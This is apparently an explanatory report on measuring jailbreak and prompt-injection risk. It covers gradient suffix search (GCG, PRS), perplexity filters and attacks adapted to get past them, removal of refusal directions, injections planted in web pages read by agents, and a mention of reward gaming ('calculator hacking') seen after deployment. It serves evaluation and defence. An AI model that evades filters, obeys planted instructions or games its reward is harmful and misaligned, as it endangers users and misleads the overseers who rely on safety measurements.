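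Filters and other safeguards around a deployed model also make attacks succeed less often than in the laboratory. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a test without those instructions would have overstated the product's failures. But a filter is often a model too, and an attacker who has its weights can search for ways past it, as *Claudini*'s agents did with an open safeguard model.

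Account bans and rate limits restrict how many tries an attacker gets. If each try has a 0.8% chance of success, at least one of five independent tries succeeds about 4% of the time, and at least one of 100 about 55%. A laboratory success rate measured over hundreds of tries is therefore too high if the provider closes the account after five, and a single-try rate is too low if the attacker can keep going. An auditor can compare Budget@τ, which Feng and colleagues proposed, with the number of tries a provider allows. A ban doesn't interrupt a search that the attacker runs on a surrogate model on their own computer.

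The last question is whether the answer helps the attacker. Judges mostly measure whether the model complied, and a compliant answer can be wrong or no better than a web search, so the laboratory success rate is again too high. This correction doesn't apply when the output itself is the harm, as with an insult or an unauthorised payment.

A laboratory success rate covers one search with one compute budget, so it may greatly understate the whole system's vulnerability, even if it overstates the danger from suffixes. Attackers can use stronger searches, including those designed by AI agents, or abandon token search for another kind of attack.

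### Filters for unnatural text

Suffixes from GCG are usually gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. A perplexity filter measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict and blocks the text if its perplexity is above some threshold. More natural text has lower perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 100 options.

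A perplexity of 100 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 100 options.

In their experiments with the word "purple", Kim and colleagues found that perplexity perfectly separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts. When they searched again, accounting for the filter, they found prompts with much lower perplexity than natural ones. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reports more success with a filter that checks the prompt one window at a time. When the attack used the strongest fluency penalty that left it effective, nearly all of its prompts passed a filter on the whole text, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Perplexity filtering also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts.

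*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) replaces the language model in the filter with counts of bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens, from a trillion tokens of text. If "thank" occurs 1,000 times and "you" follows it 700 times, the probability of "you" after "thank" is about 0.7. The filter computes perplexity over eight tokens at a time, with a threshold that lets 99.9% of natural text through. The paper's threat model, which specifies what the attacker and the defender can do, requires the attacker's prompt to pass this filter.

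A bigram filter gives the same score whichever model is under attack, so researchers can compare attacks on different models. It needs only a table lookup, and anyone can see which pairs of tokens caused a rejection. Boreiko and colleagues also adapted each attack to the filter. For GCG, they allowed only replacement tokens that would pass. The table gives average success rates on ten open models:

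| Attack | Original attack, no filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The filter stopped almost all of the original GCG and PRS prompts but barely helped against the adapted versions. PRS was by far the strongest attack, even though it uses no gradients and combines a handwritten template with a random search for a suffix.

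The choice of filter affected the attacker's compute more than the success rate. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the bigram filter cut PRS's success rate from 90% to 62% and raised the median compute per attack from 3.4 × 10¹⁶ to 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. A filter that used Llama-2's own perplexity gave the same 62%, but the attack took 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Boreiko and colleagues warn that an evaluator with limited compute could mistake this higher compute requirement for robustness.

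A stricter threshold, which lets through 95% of natural text, kept PRS's success rate on Llama-2-7B to about 25% or less, but it causes more false alarms. The false alarm rate also depends on the language, because the counts came from mostly English text. Even at the lenient threshold, the filter rejected 0.3% of HarmBench requests in English, 29% of their German translations and 69% of their Finnish ones.

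Some attacks can get past a defence without being adapted to it. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) produced suffixes that read like ordinary instructions, so perplexity filters tuned to GCG were not enough to stop them. The natural wording did not help against a filter that judges the meaning of the answer. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that attacks adapted to a published defence usually defeated it.

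### Open models, closed models and agents

Laboratory tests of an open-weight model resemble real attacks, because the attacker can run the search on the target itself, without filters, bans or any need for transfer. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a suffix can do. Even a model with a rate near zero has little protection, since the attacker can also fine-tune it or remove the refusal direction from its activations, as Cakar and colleagues did on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting harm depends mainly on the model's capabilities. An open model that matched today's closed ones would offer the same abilities without their filters and account checks.

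Every step in the calculation above applies to a closed model behind an interface. The success rate of a search on an open model usually overestimates how often the resulting suffixes will work on the closed one. If a developer runs the search on its own closed model, the success rate instead measures what an attacker could do after stealing the weights.

An agent that reads untrusted text is harder to defend because an attacker can plant an instruction in a web page or document and get another try each time an agent reads it. Each try also comes from someone else's account. If an injection works 0.1% of the time and agents read the page 5,000 times, the attacker can expect five successes, and the chance of none is below 1%. One success may be enough if the agent can send money or reveal a password. A laboratory success rate for a single reading therefore understates the total risk, though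 limiting what the agent may do without a person's approval can reduce the harm.

Success rates for agents need a clear unit for the same reason. According to Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog's summary of a system card, adaptive injections against coding agents had success rates of 0.41% on Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% on Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% were the chance per attempt and attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The agent would be far safer if 0.41% were instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked.

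### Worst cases and ordinary use

A success rate of 90% means that the search found a working prompt for 90% of the requests, not that 90% of users, or even of malicious users, will get a harmful answer. With Llama 3's vocabulary there are about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token suffixes. Even if 10⁵⁰ of them worked, a randomly chosen one would have a 1 in 10⁵² chance of working. People don't type tokens at random, but they are also unlikely to type a GCG suffix by accident.

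The opposite mistake is to trust an ordinary test to find rare failures. Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability 10⁻⁶ per query. In a billion queries, the expected number of occurrences is

$$10^9 \times 10^{-6} = 1{,}000$$

but the chance that a test of 10,000 queries finds none is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 99\%$$

If the test queries resemble real ones, a developer would need about three million of them for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

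OpenAI has tested a way to predict, before release, how often a model will misbehave in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

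The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", a form of gaming the training reward. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real number was 35.2. The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved.

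The study also shows that prompts chosen to be difficult are poor predictors of how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI has a test set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, this set correctly predicted the direction of change in 54% of cases, little better than chance. The simulation was right in 92% of the same cases. The test set did not include prompts from a token search, which are even further from ordinary use.

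The simulation can also miss rare misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues said in advance that they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its frequency was at least about 3 in 100,000. The behaviour in the example above is 30 times rarer. They still recommend stress tests for behaviours this rare.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A token search can find a rare failure, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used gradients to estimate how often a small model would produce a particular token under greedy decoding, given prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, such as strings of random English words.

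Their main technique, importance sampling, draws prompts from another distribution *q*, under which the rare output is common, and then corrects for the change:

$$P(M(x) = t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, \mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's output, and the last term is 1 if that output is *t* and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10% of the prompts from *q* produce the token, and each of these prompts is 100,000 times more likely under *q* than under *p*. The estimate is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one in a million, and a few hundred samples might be enough to get it.

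Wu and Hilton used gradients in two ways to build *q*. ITGIS treats each position in the prompt separately and gives more probability to tokens that the average gradient suggests will favour the target. MHIS adapts GCG. It picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that controls how likely each prompt is to be visited. Ordinary GCG always moves to the best candidate, so it doesn't provide these probabilities.

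A third method, QLD, records the model's final activations on random prompts instead of searching for prompts that work. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent, so 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

To check the estimates, the researchers ran models with one, two and four layers on 4.3 billion random prompts from each of eight distributions. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of them even once. The table converts their average squared errors on a logarithmic scale into the factor by which an estimate typically missed:

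| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS, adapted from GCG | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The method based on GCG was the most accurate on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because tokens interact more in larger models, and ITGIS can't account for those interactions. An estimate that is off by a factor of five is still useful when the possible answers span a factor of 10,000. But the researchers had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't have those probabilities.

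The experimental setup was much simpler than a deployed chatbot. The models were tiny, the prompts consisted of independently drawn tokens, and the target behaviour was outputting a single token, which a filter could block. Importance sampling also fails when the search can't find any prompt that produces the behaviour. QLD avoids this weakness in principle, but it performed worse in these experiments.

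In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to answers rather than prompts, using models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They kept the request fixed, created an unsafe version of the model by pushing its activations away from refusal, and sampled answers from the unsafe version. Weighting each answer by its probability under the original model gave estimates as good as those from plain sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴.

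Without any attack, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests under greedy decoding, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples per request. An automatic judge classified the answers, and with so many per request, even a low false-positive rate could inflate the 74% figure considerably. Harmless-looking changes in wording shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is a poor guide to how the model will respond to similar ones.

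Both methods need the model's weights, but RareTrap, introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only its answers. It samples prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, generates variations of them and repeats. If three rounds each keep the top tenth and a fifth of the final prompts cross the threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. With as few as 200 queries, RareTrap estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would write excessively long answers. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's embeddings, and the researchers caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

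### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a few hundred queries to predict what would happen over tens of thousands. Erik Jones also led the work on ARCA, but this method doesn't search for prompts. It measures each test query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour, and converts it to a score:

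$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the riskiest queries the logarithm of the share with a score above ψ is close to a straight line:

$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the highest score on the line rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 1,000 queries would then have a probability of about 6%, the riskiest of 10,000 about 18%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 36%.

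The main experiments used Claude models from 2024 and model-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Its average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. A few large errors evidently account for much of that average, since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

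The team also predicted the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries would produce the behaviour. Predictions made from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword, predictions for the riskiest query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

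No test covered a billion queries, so forecasts at that scale assume the line stays straight. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who changes tactics breaks that assumption, and a forecast based on normal traffic would not account for a suffix that someone found by search and posted online.

### What developers report

Developers' publications from 2026 describe tests against jailbreaks and prompt injection but do not make clear how much those tests rely on gradient-based search. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier tests and then ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers. Those attackers may have used gradients, prompts written in ordinary language, or both.

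Most of the reported results compare a model with an earlier one. OpenAI states that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also protects the product with classifiers, after-the-fact reviews and stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky, so the other 8.5% is not the rate of successful attacks on the whole product. OpenAI also reports in its system card that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

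Outside tests of closed models must use other attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed tricks for disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revise the prompt after each failure. In an earlier version, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest of these, a tree-of-attacks search like TAP, succeeded on 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8. Successes were identified by judge models, so the true figure may differ. Human attackers can find more successful attacks, as they did in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues.

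Some public tests labeled as token search only try stored suffixes and don't run a new search. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a test in which the scanner Garak tried stored GCG suffixes on Google's Gemma-3n-E4B. All 26 attempts failed, but a new search using the model's weights, which anyone can download, might well find suffixes that work.

### Gradient search as part of an audit

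Gradient search is most worth including in an audit when the auditor has the weights and wants to know whether a defence works. It can find failures that no tester would think of, and it takes little compute compared with training the model. *Claudini* argues that agents which design and run such searches should be the minimum standard for testing a defence, because they automate adapting an attack to the defence. Attackers who obtain the weights can use such agents too, and Howe and colleagues' results suggest that, at a fixed model size, the compute attackers need grows more slowly than the compute defenders need.

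Jones, Tong and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice, and can miss common ones because it gets stuck or explores the wrong kind of input. An auditor could spend months fixing failures on gibberish prompts while users get harmful answers with ordinary sentences. Boreiko and colleagues found that on Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded on 10% of requests and PRS, which needs no gradients, on 97%, so an audit that used only GCG would have made the model look safe.

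Gradient search still belongs in an audit when the weights are available, but both objections are reasons not to rely on it alone. For a closed chatbot, attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language deserve priority because outsiders can use them, and replayed conversations give a better estimate of everyday failures. For an agent, the search should target the harmful action and cover the places where untrusted text can enter. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, gradient search should be routine, along with tests of how easily further training removes the model's refusals.
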